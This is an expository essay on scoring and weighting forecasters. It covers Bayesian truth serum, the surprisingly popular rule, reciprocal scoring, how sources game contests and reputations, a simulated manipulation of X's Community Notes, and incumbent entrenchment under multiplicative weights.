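The original form of peer prediction requires the organizer to know how people's observations are related. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) identifies two ways to avoid this requirement. One is to give people many similar tasks, as Dasgupta and Ghosh did. The other is to ask people what they expect others to say, which works even for a single question. Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed this second method in 2004 and called it Bayesian truth serum.

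Each person answers the question and forecasts what share of the group will give each answer. The score for the answer is:

ln(*x* / *y*)

Here *x* is the share of people who gave that answer, and *y* is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share. If the group's forecast was 25% for "no" and 75% for "yes", but 35% answer "no" and 65% answer "yes", each person who said "no" scores ln(0.35/0.25) = 0.34 and each person who said "yes" scores ln(0.65/0.75) = −0.14.

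The organizer gets the geometric mean of *n* forecasts by multiplying them together and taking the *n*th root. It is the natural average here because it makes the answer's score equal the average of ln(*x*/forecast) over everyone's forecasts. Low forecasts reduce the geometric mean more than they reduce the ordinary average. If half the group forecasts 10% for "no" and half forecasts 40%, the ordinary average is 25% but the geometric mean is 20%, and "no" scores 0.56. A single forecast of 0% would make the score infinite, so the organizer has to set a minimum forecast above 0%.

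People also get a score for their forecasts. For each possible answer, the organizer calculates:

*x* × ln(own forecast / *x*)

The sum over all the answers is the forecast score. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, and the organizer can multiply it by a constant to make forecasts count for more or less. In the example, someone who forecast 25% for "no" gets 0.35 × ln(0.25/0.35) + 0.65 × ln(0.75/0.65) = −0.02.

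This rewards honesty even though nobody knows in advance which answer will be more common than forecast, because people reasonably treat their own experience as evidence about other people's. After her bad experience, Clara expects 46% of buyers to say "bad", while buyers who had a good experience expect only 29%. The group's average forecast will therefore be lower than Clara's, so she expects "bad" to be more common than the group forecasts. In a large group of honest buyers, her expected score is 0.15 for saying "bad" and −0.19 for saying "good". The organizer doesn't need to know any of the probabilities behind these figures.

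The argument assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs about how common each experience might be, and differs only in what they have seen since. If Clara knows she is unusually fussy, her bad experience tells her little about other buyers, and she may do better by saying "good". People who disagree about politics or religion often don't start from the same beliefs either.

The group also has to be large enough that one person's answer barely changes the shares. In a panel of five, each answer is 20% of the total. Later versions work with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that in one of them, everyone earns the highest possible reward if they all give the same answer.

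Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) report in *Reciprocal Scoring* that one team found the method makes people more honest in online surveys. But an honest answer can still be wrong, so a compiler also needs to know whether a high score is evidence that an answer is true.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but most people say it is Philadelphia because that is the large, famous city they associate with the state. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used this example to show how an informed minority's answer can prevail over the majority's. Their rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

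People who said "yes" expected almost everyone to agree with them. Those who said "no" expected to be in the minority, presumably because they could see why others would choose Philadelphia. The average forecast for "yes" was therefore very high, and the actual share was lower, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work by imagining two possible worlds. In the real one, Philadelphia isn't the capital and 60% of people say yes. In the other, it is the capital and 90% say yes. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their forecasts of the share saying yes fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share, 60%, is below the average forecast, which points to "no".

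Weighting votes by confidence wouldn't achieve the same result. Prelec and colleagues constructed two example questions on which people vote the same way with the same confidence, but the correct answers differ. The other question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
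| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes that yes voters forecast | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters forecast | 71% | 25% |
| Average forecast | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Someone who saw only the first three rows couldn't tell the questions apart, but the forecasts distinguish them by showing what people would expect to see if they were wrong.

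The researchers tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups of 51, 32 and 33 people, mostly students, judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital. Another 39 people, recruited online, answered 80 trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant. Art professionals and MIT graduate students estimated the prices of 90 artworks.

Overall, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Where the researchers had asked about confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote and 22% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant.

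For the artworks, the rule corrects the majority's bias towards low prices. Everyone knows that most art is cheap, so each person leans towards a low price, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. Shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a work was classed as expensive when about a quarter of the professionals called it expensive.

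On state capitals, the rule cut errors by 48%. But every question named the state's largest city, so the test was full of the kind of trap the rule is designed for. On the trivia questions, the rule cut errors by only 14%, even though the majority had been wrong on about half of them in earlier trials, leaving plenty of room for improvement. People had forecast a split between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia questions, compared with 22% of the other items. Prelec and colleagues suggest that these forecasts gave the rule little chance to overturn the majority. Perhaps people had no idea what others would say and guessed a number near the middle.

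A small replication could easily miss a real benefit. In the researchers' simulations, the majority was right 86% of the time and the surprisingly popular answer was almost always right in large groups. Even so, a study with 30 people and 50 questions found a statistically significant advantage only 40% of the time.

The theory guarantees only the best answer given the evidence people have. If that evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer can be wrong. It can also be wrong when people misjudge what others believe. Suppose 15% of a group believes the Moon landings were faked, but the average forecast is 5%. The conspiracy theory is then surprisingly popular, and the Bayesian truth serum gives each believer ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10 for that answer. In the ideal model this would be strong evidence that the believers were right, but here it only shows that they keep quiet or that the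 rest of the group doesn't know many of them.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues use a simpler approach, which they call reciprocal scoring. They divide forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast.

Karger and colleagues wanted the method mainly for questions about policy. If someone asks how many Americans will die of COVID-19 with and without a government mask mandate, forecasters may give a higher number for the mandate even if they think masks save lives, because a mandate is more likely when deaths are rising. To avoid this, Karger and colleagues asked what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately and everything else stayed the same. Policymakers need an answer to that question, but nobody can check the answer against events.

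They illustrate the risk with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, all look up a quick estimate of 100 million, or all do serious research and arrive at 500 million. Each of these is an equilibrium. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and expect that research would lead them to the same number, they can win only by doing it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes the more general point that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

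Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 with ten questions about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, whose answers would be known by the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The accuracy group could win prizes for accurate forecasts, the reciprocal group could win prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third group was only entered in a lottery. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the typical scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. Superforecasters scored −0.87. On a measure that also counted how well people judged their uncertainty, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61).

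People who try to match good forecasters do about as well as people who try to predict the outcome, at least when the answer is a few weeks away. Those questions came with plenty of data, and the best way to guess what a superforecaster would say about oil prices is to study oil prices. Studying the subject may be less helpful for guessing what superforecasters would say about the next century.

In August 2020, the researchers used the method on questions whose answers couldn't be checked. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted US COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies or policy combinations. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a strict three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 in 2020.

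Agreement between the teams didn't make them accurate. They also forecast how many people would die if policy didn't change, and the researchers could check those forecasts. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Later studies supported the forecasters' low ranking of bans on large gatherings but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single measure. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was considerably stricter than many imposed in the United States.

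A forecaster can also profit by hiding what they know. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, typically differing from it by about 15%. Karger and colleagues' own model shows why. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right and about winning the prize, and loses satisfaction in proportion to the square of each error. Their best report is then:

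(*a* × own belief + *b* × expected forecast of the other team) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is how much forecasters care about the truth and *b* is how much they care about the prize. If they believe the probability is 60%, expect the other team to say 20%, and care equally about the truth and the prize, they should report 40%. If they care four times as much about the prize, they should report 28%. The model predicts honesty only because it assumes that forecasters expect the other team's view to match their own.

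In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring for long-range forecasts and for judging measures to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The choice of peers would matter a great deal. A forecaster paid to match the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament should put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and one paid to match the specialists should put it at about 6%, whatever either forecaster believes. Reciprocal scoring can't show the compiler which group to trust, though it can get more careful work out of a group the compiler already trusts.

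### The problem of the lone correct source

Suppose someone had asked 100 specialists in 1983 whether a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, and only Barry Marshall had said yes. What score would each method have given him?

In peer prediction, Marshall's score depends on how his answer changes the forecast of a colleague's answer. His colleagues hadn't seen his data, so the correct forecast is that they will say no whatever he reports, and he gets the same score for either answer. If the organizer wrongly assumes that a "yes" from him raises the chance of another "yes" from 1% to 20%, Marshall's expected score is −0.24 if he tells the truth and −0.06 if he goes along with the others.

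Using many tasks doesn't help. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule scores people on how much more often they agree about the same task than about different ones. A source whose answers are unrelated to anyone else's agrees equally often in both cases, so it averages zero. The rule is designed to give that score to people who answer at random, and it can't distinguish them from someone who sees what no one else can. If a misleading clue fools everyone else but not the source, the source will agree with them less often than chance and score below zero.

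The Bayesian truth serum can reward a lone dissenter, but the score doesn't depend on whether he is right. Suppose 100 specialists are asked whether bacteria cause ulcers, and only Marshall says yes. If the group forecast that 0.5% would say yes, he scores ln(1/0.5) = 0.69. If other specialists had heard about his theory and the forecast was 3%, he scores ln(1/3) = −1.10. A specialist who was alone in blaming ulcers on the phases of the Moon could get the same scores.

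An informed minority does better, as long as the majority underestimates its size. Suppose 10% of a group knows the truth and forecasts its own share correctly, while the other 90% expects only 2% to disagree with them. The average forecast for the minority's answer is 2.8%, well below its actual 10% share, so the answer is surprisingly popular and wins. But if press coverage of the dispute leads the other 90% to expect 15% to disagree, the average forecast rises to 14.5% and the same answer loses, although nobody's evidence has changed. The surprisingly popular rule therefore suits specialized knowledge that few people have heard of, and is least reliable for well-known contrarian claims.

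Reciprocal scoring gives Marshall a direct reason to keep his discovery to himself. Karger and colleagues argue that a forecaster who has read an important article in a little-known language should ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. They suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But if each has a 0.1% chance, which seems more realistic for an unpublished set of biopsies, the chance that they all miss it rises to 95%.

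Letting the lone source explain themselves may help. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), who apply peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, point out that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong. People who know that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital can predict that others will say Philadelphia, but people who think it's Philadelphia are unlikely to predict that anyone will say Harrisburg. A compiler could ask dissenters and experts to predict what the other side will say and why. Their answers would show how well each side understands the view it rejects. That's weak evidence on its own, because many cranks can also describe what the experts believe.

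When only one source makes a claim, it's usually better to look for a part of it that can be checked. Marshall's theory implied that ulcers would be less likely to return if doctors cleared the infection, and a clinical trial could test that long before the profession changed its mind. Someone who makes a claim about 2100 may be able to say what it implies for the next three years. If they can't, the compiler should record the claim, leave it out of the score, and weight it by the source's record on questions that have been answered.

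## How sources game the weights

Under a proper scoring rule, a source maximizes its expected score by reporting what it believes. But many sources have other goals, such as winning a prize for coming first, ranking in the top 2%, or influencing a particular decision. These sources may do better by misreporting their beliefs or by controlling which of their claims the compiler sees.

### Exaggerating to win

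Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and one prize goes to the best score. If everyone says 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. A forecaster who says 0% while the other 99 say 70% wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. Saying 100% instead would raise that chance to 70%.

The gains disappear once everyone learns the strategy. When 70 people say 100% and 30 say 0%, each person's chance of winning is back to 1%, and nobody can improve it by switching. The winners have perfect scores without knowing anything the losers don't. The average of all 100 reports is still 70%, so a contest like this can produce a sensible combined forecast even when weights based on its scores are worthless.

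*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who care about their own score but also want to beat a rival should typically push their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case. A forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and knows that her only rival will say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, but if she says 95%, she wins if it does, which raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80% by her own estimate.

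People do this in real contests. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a data science competition site. He told Kaggle he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

One remedy, which LeCompte recommends to investors in *Why Gurus Go to Extremes*, is to move competitive forecasters' probabilities back towards 50%. The Good Judgment Project, by contrast, moved its combined forecasts away from 50% to correct for caution. A compiler should check whether past forecasts were too extreme or too cautious before choosing either adjustment.

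Sources can still be tempted to exaggerate when they compete for weight instead of a prize. The multiplicative weights algorithm multiplies a source's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, divided by the combined forecast's probability. Suppose a source with a small weight believes an event is 60% likely when the combined forecast is 40%. If it reports 60%, its weight grows by half when the event happens and shrinks by a third when it doesn't, for an expected gain of 17%. If it reports 100%, its weight either grows two and a half times or falls to zero, for an expected gain of 50%. Exaggerating is therefore the better strategy for a source that cares only about its weight after the next question, but a source that plans to answer hundreds of questions should report what it believes, because it would soon lose all its weight by exaggerating.

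### Hedging by the best forecaster

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that when one forecaster is far ahead, adding more questions to a contest does not guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. The leader can protect the lead by moving their forecasts towards everyone else's.

Suppose there are 24 questions, and the best forecaster knows which answer has a 70% chance on each. The rivals know nothing and always say 50%. Under the Brier rule, the best forecaster's chance of winning depends on what they report:

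| Report | Likelier answers that must prove right to win | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% (honest) | 15 of 24 | 85% |
| 60% | 14 of 24 | 93% |
| 51% | 13 of 24 | 97% |

At 51%, the forecaster's average advantage over the rivals is only about a tenth of what honest reports would give. A compiler who took weights from this contest would pick the right person but badly underestimate their advantage. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants stay roughly honest if each thinks they could win and neither is sure what the other will say.

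### The price of an honest contest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best strategy if it picks the winner without any randomness. Their solution is a lottery. With *n* forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, each person's chance of the prize is:

(1/*n*) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

This builds on a rule by Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak. Their *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* sets each forecaster's payment relative to the average payment to the others. Forecasters here can expect to earn the most by reporting honestly, for the same reason as under the relative score.

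However, skill hardly affects who wins the lottery. Among 100 forecasters, someone who scores 0.90 when the others average 0.75 has a 1.15% chance of winning, and even a perfect forecaster can't have more than a 2% chance. A compiler could skip the lottery and use these probabilities as weights. A source would then maximize its expected weight by reporting honestly, but no source could get more than twice the average weight.

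A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster almost certainly wins, but the number needed can be large. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives 70% to the likelier answer on every question, and a single rival always says 50%. The better forecaster wins each lottery 52% of the time and needs about 1,700 questions for a 95% chance of the prize. If both reported honestly and the prize went to the higher total score, about 60 questions would be enough.

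### Staying close to protect a reputation

Professional forecasters usually care about clients and careers as well as rankings. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) show that concern for clients and careers can push forecasts toward the consensus, while competing for rankings can push them away from it.

Suppose public information points to economic growth of 2%, a forecaster's own analysis points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 3%. In a large contest where everyone who is right shares the prize, the forecaster should say about 3.2%, because fewer rivals will share the prize if that forecast is right.

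A forecaster who wants to look well informed should shade forecasts toward the public view, at least if clients take forecasts at face value. Suppose the public view is 2% growth and the forecaster's private analysis gives 4%. Weighing the two equally, the forecaster expects about 3%. Clients who hear 3% will work out that the analysis gave 4%. The forecaster would rather they think it gave 3%, the expected outcome, and so says 2.5%. If clients see through this, they can no longer infer exactly what the forecaster knows, and may learn only whether the private analysis was above or below the public view. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found some support for the theory in a laboratory. People were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain, though they also behaved in ways the standard theory didn't predict.

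In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012) looked for these effects in 1,318 forecasts of annual US growth that *Business Week* published for 1972 to 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, when the honest weight was 0.13. The excess weight is more consistent with forecasters trying to win a contest than with concern for their reputations. Marinovic et al. acknowledge that it could also reflect overconfidence. If forecasters started with different beliefs, the estimate would overstate the exaggeration.

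If forecasters shade their public forecasts to look good, their anonymous forecasts should be different. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were even more spread out in an anonymous survey than in a named one. But people in the industry said forecasters often send the anonymous survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

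A compiler can test for exaggeration without knowing its cause. The errors in honest forecasts shouldn't depend on whether the forecasts were high or low. If a source's high forecasts tend to be too high and its low ones too low, the compiler can shrink them all towards the consensus. This takes a long record, and a source that learns about the correction can exaggerate more to cancel it.

### One owner, many accounts

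Someone with 1,024 accounts can post a different sequence of ten yes-or-no predictions from each, covering every possible sequence. One account is certain to be right every time, and ten others will be right nine times out of ten. The owner then abandons the other accounts and presents the perfect one as the work of a skilled forecaster.

Getting enough accounts to fake a forecasting record isn't much of an obstacle. In August 2026, X said it had found a network of about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Nobody has accused its operators of faking forecasting records, but that many accounts could cover every possible sequence of 17 yes-or-no calls. Even two entries can help. Kaggle's basketball contest allowed each person two, so an entrant could pick a different winner in each for one uncertain game, so that one entry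 would be right.

A compiler who can see all 1,024 accounts won't be fooled. Their hit rates average exactly 50% and vary exactly as much as chance would produce, so the shrinkage formula gives the account with a perfect record no extra credit. The trick works when the failed accounts are hidden or seem to belong to unrelated people. Clues include accounts that opened together, made opposite calls at the same moments, and went silent after their first mistake.

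Charging for each account is a stronger defense. Suppose each of the 1,024 accounts starts with $1 and bets everything at even odds ten times. The perfect account ends with $1,024 and the others with nothing, so the owner has the same total as at the start. If wealth sets the weights, the owner gains nothing by splitting it among accounts. A compiler who gives each new account a free starting weight gives this owner 1,024 of them. Checking identities would also stop this, but it would exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

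### Choosing what goes on the record

A source with a single account can get a similar effect by deleting its wrong calls. If it makes 20 calls, gets 10 right and deletes eight of the 10 it got wrong, it appears to have been right 83% of the time. The compiler can prevent this by saving every claim on the day it appears, as long as they started following the source before knowing how it would do.

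A source can also inflate its record by stopping at a good moment. Someone who calls coin flips has an 82% chance of having more hits than misses at some point in the first 20 calls. If they stop then, their record overstates their skill, even though every call in it is genuine. A compiler can reduce a source's weight when it goes quiet, but this also penalizes specialists who speak only when they have something to say.

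Easy questions are less of a problem under the relative score, but sources that wait for others to forecast first are harder to deal with. In a contest for the closest guess, the last person to guess has an advantage. If a rival has forecast 3.0% inflation and you think it will probably be higher, you can say 3.1% and win whenever you're right about the direction, except when inflation falls between 3.0% and 3.05%. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite evidence that stock analysts who publish late tend to overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information.

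A source can appear to be ahead of the consensus by waiting until just before opinion moves. Suppose a columnist learns on Monday that a leading newspaper will publish strong evidence on Tuesday, and that the consensus will rise from 20% to 60%. If the columnist says 60% on Monday and that probability is correct, the expected relative score is 0.38, the same as for someone who worked it out a year earlier. If the question is open for 100 days and scored daily, the one-day lead adds only about 0.004 to the average, so daily scoring is a good defense. Where daily scoring doesn't suit the source, the compiler can at least record how many days passed between the forecast and the move in consensus.

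### Professing the right answers

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a poll that would identify good dissenters by their answers to a few anchor questions, which he named. A commenter objected that naming them encouraged "rationalist posers to signal agreement with you" and so weakened the signal. Yudkowsky replied that you obviously wouldn't use those questions to poll readers of the forum where he had published them. Someone then asked whether he was keeping other questions in reserve.

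Suppose 500 people in the poll reached the right answers by careful thought, and 40% of them believe in cold fusion. Another 1,500 gave the same answers because they had learned which ones impress people, and 10% of them believe in it. The pollster sees 2,000 people who answered every anchor question correctly, of whom 17.5% believe in cold fusion, so the careful group's unusual opinion is mostly lost in the average.

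Some people give borrowed answers without trying to fool the pollster. Another commenter pointed out that a view can be contrarian in society at large but ordinary among someone's friends or colleagues. A person surrounded by believers in many-worlds may accept it without ever having disagreed with anyone they know. One suggestion was to ask people who they know as well as what they think, so that the pollster could spot groups that share their answers.

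Secret anchors would be harder to fake, but outsiders couldn't check whether the pollster had chosen them fairly, and each could leak after one use. Roger Cooke's method for expert panels has the same weakness if experts can find out the answers to the test questions. Forecasts are safer anchors because nobody can look up the answers in advance, but the pollster has to wait for them to resolve, and they can't replace anchors on philosophical questions that will never resolve.

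### Saving up a reputation

A patient source can cheat by being honest about small matters for years and then lying about a large one, a strategy the scoring rules barely penalize.

Suppose a source averages 0.11 above the consensus over 100 questions, for a total relative score of 11, and then wants to mislead people about a company merger. It agrees with the consensus that the merger has a 20% chance, but reports 90%. Its expected relative score for the lie is −1.36, which would lower its average from 0.11 to 0.095. That is a tiny loss if the lie is worth a million dollars.

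Multiplying the score for important questions by a number chosen in advance increases the penalty for the lie. If the merger counts a hundred times as much as an ordinary question, the expected loss is 136, more than ten times the credit the source has built up. But one unlucky, honest forecast can then destroy a good record, and the penalty doesn't deter a source who plans to retire after lying. The compiler could instead cap any one source's weight on questions where lying would bring a large gain, but this would also limit a good source's influence when it matters most.

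There is little direct evidence of how often sources do this. In a model by Marinovic and colleagues where the market rewards optimism, better-informed forecasters bias their forecasts more than less-informed ones. They also cite research in which stock analysts' personal reputations seemed to restrain conflicts of interest, which suggests that many analysts would rather keep a good reputation than exploit it.

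### A simulated attack on Community Notes

Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, is a useful test case because it is large, its code is public, and it drops raters who too often disagree with the final decisions. Bao Tran Truong and colleagues at Indiana University attacked a simulated copy of it for their paper *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*.

The system doesn't simply count votes. It treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

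rating = general tendency to rate notes helpful + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's bias × note's bias)

If people with opposite biases all like a note, bias can't explain their ratings, so the system estimates that the note is helpful. It publishes a note if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its estimated bias is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Nobody knows how helpful a real note truly is, so Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes, each with a known helpfulness and bias, and 10,750 raters. They generated about 1.84 million ratings, matching the real system's mix of ratings and their distribution across notes and raters. They then ran X's code from June 2025 on these ratings and compared its decisions with the correct ones.

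In a smaller trial where everyone rated every note, the code missed only 1.3% of helpful notes. With realistically sparse ratings, it missed 30–40% even when all the raters were honest and unpolarized, and over 80% in less favorable conditions.

The researchers then added bad raters. One kind rated unhelpful notes honestly but marked down any note good enough to publish. When these raters made up about 12% of the total, the system published only unhelpful notes. If they marked down good notes only about 70% of the time, it took just over 20% of raters to produce the same result.

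The filter on raters explains the sudden collapse. When fewer than about 10% of raters were bad, the filter caught nearly all of them. Near 12%, bad raters began to change the final decisions, and their records looked good once those decisions matched their ratings. A compiler who judges sources against a consensus that those sources help to set could have the same problem.

Coordinated raters gave low ratings only to helpful notes that leaned one way politically. When they made up about 20% of raters, they blocked every helpful note on that side without affecting the other side. The share of targeted notes published fell from around 20% to 1%. When ordinary raters were polarized or chose notes by political side, coordinated groups making up between 5% and 19% of raters could block nine in ten of the helpful notes they targeted. Many of the raters the filter removed during these attacks were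 honest, and switching it off made little difference to the results.

These thresholds are specific to the simulation. It assumed that bad raters could tell exactly which notes deserved publication, and it reduced all political disagreement to a single left-right scale. The 12% figure comes from one run at each setting. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X has also changed the system by tightening its rating thresholds and, since late 2025, using a second model to publish some notes with fewer ratings. Reaching 12% of the 1.15 million raters in X's data would require about 138,000 people to coordinate.

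### Campaigns against single notes

A real campaign can target a single note, which takes far fewer people. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism described such efforts in CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). In March 2025, an account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note correcting it earned a Helpful rating in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that rating. The Tow Center found at least 20 other appeals by Shadow of Ezra's channel and another called The General.

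That doesn't prove the appeal brought the note down, since notes can lose their status without a campaign. A missing note isn't a sign of manipulation either, since most notes never collect enough agreement. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that a NewsGuard study found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it checked about the 2026 US midterm elections. But the case shows a gap in filtering people by their records, because a subscriber who rates 30 notes sensibly and joins one campaign still has an excellent record.

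*Gaming Consensus* (2026) used real data from X to examine the opposite attack, publishing bad notes. The system infers a rater's political position from past ratings, so an attacker can make some accounts look left-wing and others right-wing, then have them all endorse the same note. Fewer than ten ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. The attack combines many identities with a reputation built up in advance, in this case a reputation for disagreeing with each other.

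As part of that work, X adopted a defense called population sample filtering. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in published notes from one side. This check would work against a long campaign but not against an attack on a single note. It also relies on the system's own estimates of which side a note favors, which become less accurate during an attack.

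## How weights can entrench incumbents

Even if nobody cheats, a source can keep a large weight it no longer deserves. The large weight pulls the consensus towards the source's own view. If the compiler judges every source against that consensus, this one looks more accurate than it is and gains still more weight.

Suppose an incumbent holds 60% of the weight and a newcomer holds 40%. On a series of questions that nobody can check, the incumbent always says 30% and the newcomer always says 70%. The first consensus is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%. If the compiler scores both sources against this consensus instead of the outcome, the incumbent scores 0.07 better, so multiplicative weights raise its share. That moves the next consensus closer to 30% and widens the incumbent's lead on the next question. After 12 questions, the incumbent has more than 90% of the weight, even though none of its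 forecasts has been checked against an outcome.

Scoring sources against real outcomes breaks this loop, especially if the compiler also leaves each source out of the benchmark used to score it. But a newcomer still needs a record to get weight, and may be unable to build one without some weight or at least an invitation.

### A thousandfold head start

As with wealth in the Kelly market, an incumbent with a thousand times a newcomer's weight is 6.9 log points ahead. A newcomer who gains 0.05 log points on the incumbent per checkable claim catches up after about 138 claims, which takes about seven years at 20 claims a year.

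The delay does limited harm because, under multiplicative weights, the combined forecast can never finish more than about 6.9 points behind the newcomer, even if the compiler starts with the wrong favorite. But this holds only if the compiler scores the newcomer on all those questions, since a newcomer who is never asked can't catch up.

The compiler can shorten the wait by making past scores, including the head start, fade over time. If they fade by 2% per question, an incumbent's lead of *L* becomes 0.98*L* − 0.05 after the next question. A lead of 6.9 then reaches zero after about 66 questions.

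If the incumbent really is better, by the same 0.05 per question, its lead keeps growing when there is no fade. With a 2% fade, the lead settles at about 2.5 points, where the fade cancels each new gain, and the incumbent ends up with 92% of the weight instead of nearly all of it. That reduction does little harm, but luck can do more. If the difference between the two sources' scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 on a single question, the faded lead will swing by about 4 points either way, and the worse source will often be ahead.

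| Fade per question | Questions for a better newcomer to draw level | How often a better incumbent is behind in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 138 | Almost never (1% after 1,000 questions) |
| 0.5% | 105 | 11% |
| 2% | 66 | 27% |
| 5% | 40 | 35% |

Giving older results less weight is worthwhile if sources' abilities change, but it mostly discards evidence if they are stable. The Good Judgment Project's rankings correlated much less from one season to the next than within a season, which is a reason to discount older results somewhat.

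### Early success assigned at random

It's hard to tell from ordinary records whether early success causes later success or both reflect quality. Several experiments have separated these explanations by assigning early success arbitrarily.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, studied 101,281 comments on a news site and gave a random selection of them an immediate upvote. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote those comments, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average. Random downvotes had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected them.

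Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues (2014), in *Field Experiments of Success-Breeds-Success Dynamics*, gave money to randomly chosen projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter. About 70% of those projects later attracted other donors, compared with 39% of projects that got no gift. Favorable ratings for randomly chosen reviews on Epinions, a product review site, also led to more favorable ratings. However, larger initial gifts didn't help much more than small ones.

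For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts ran a website where 12,207 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Partway through, they reversed the popularity chart for some visitors, so that the least popular song appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity.

Comments and songs have no verified outcome, so these experiments are most relevant where scores depend on opinion. They suggest that a lucky start can have lasting effects, but high quality can overcome them. The best songs could recover partly because every song stayed on the site and anyone could play it, a chance that a newcomer without access to questions doesn't have.

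### UMA's token votes

Polymarket relies on an outside system, UMA, to decide most of its outcomes. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond. If nobody disputes the answer within a set period, it stands. On Polymarket's newer contracts, a first dispute usually restarts the process, and a further one can send the question to UMA token holders, who vote with their staked tokens. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that only about 1.5% of proposals face a dispute and that voters lose part of their stake if they vote incorrectly.

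*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the winning vote defines the correct answer. Someone who votes for the truth against the majority therefore loses tokens, and with them some influence over the next vote. This is the same loop as in the opening example. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on decentralized prediction markets, says that the system often works because the truth is the obvious answer for voters to agree on. But voters may be afraid to choose the truth if large holders have visibly backed another answer.

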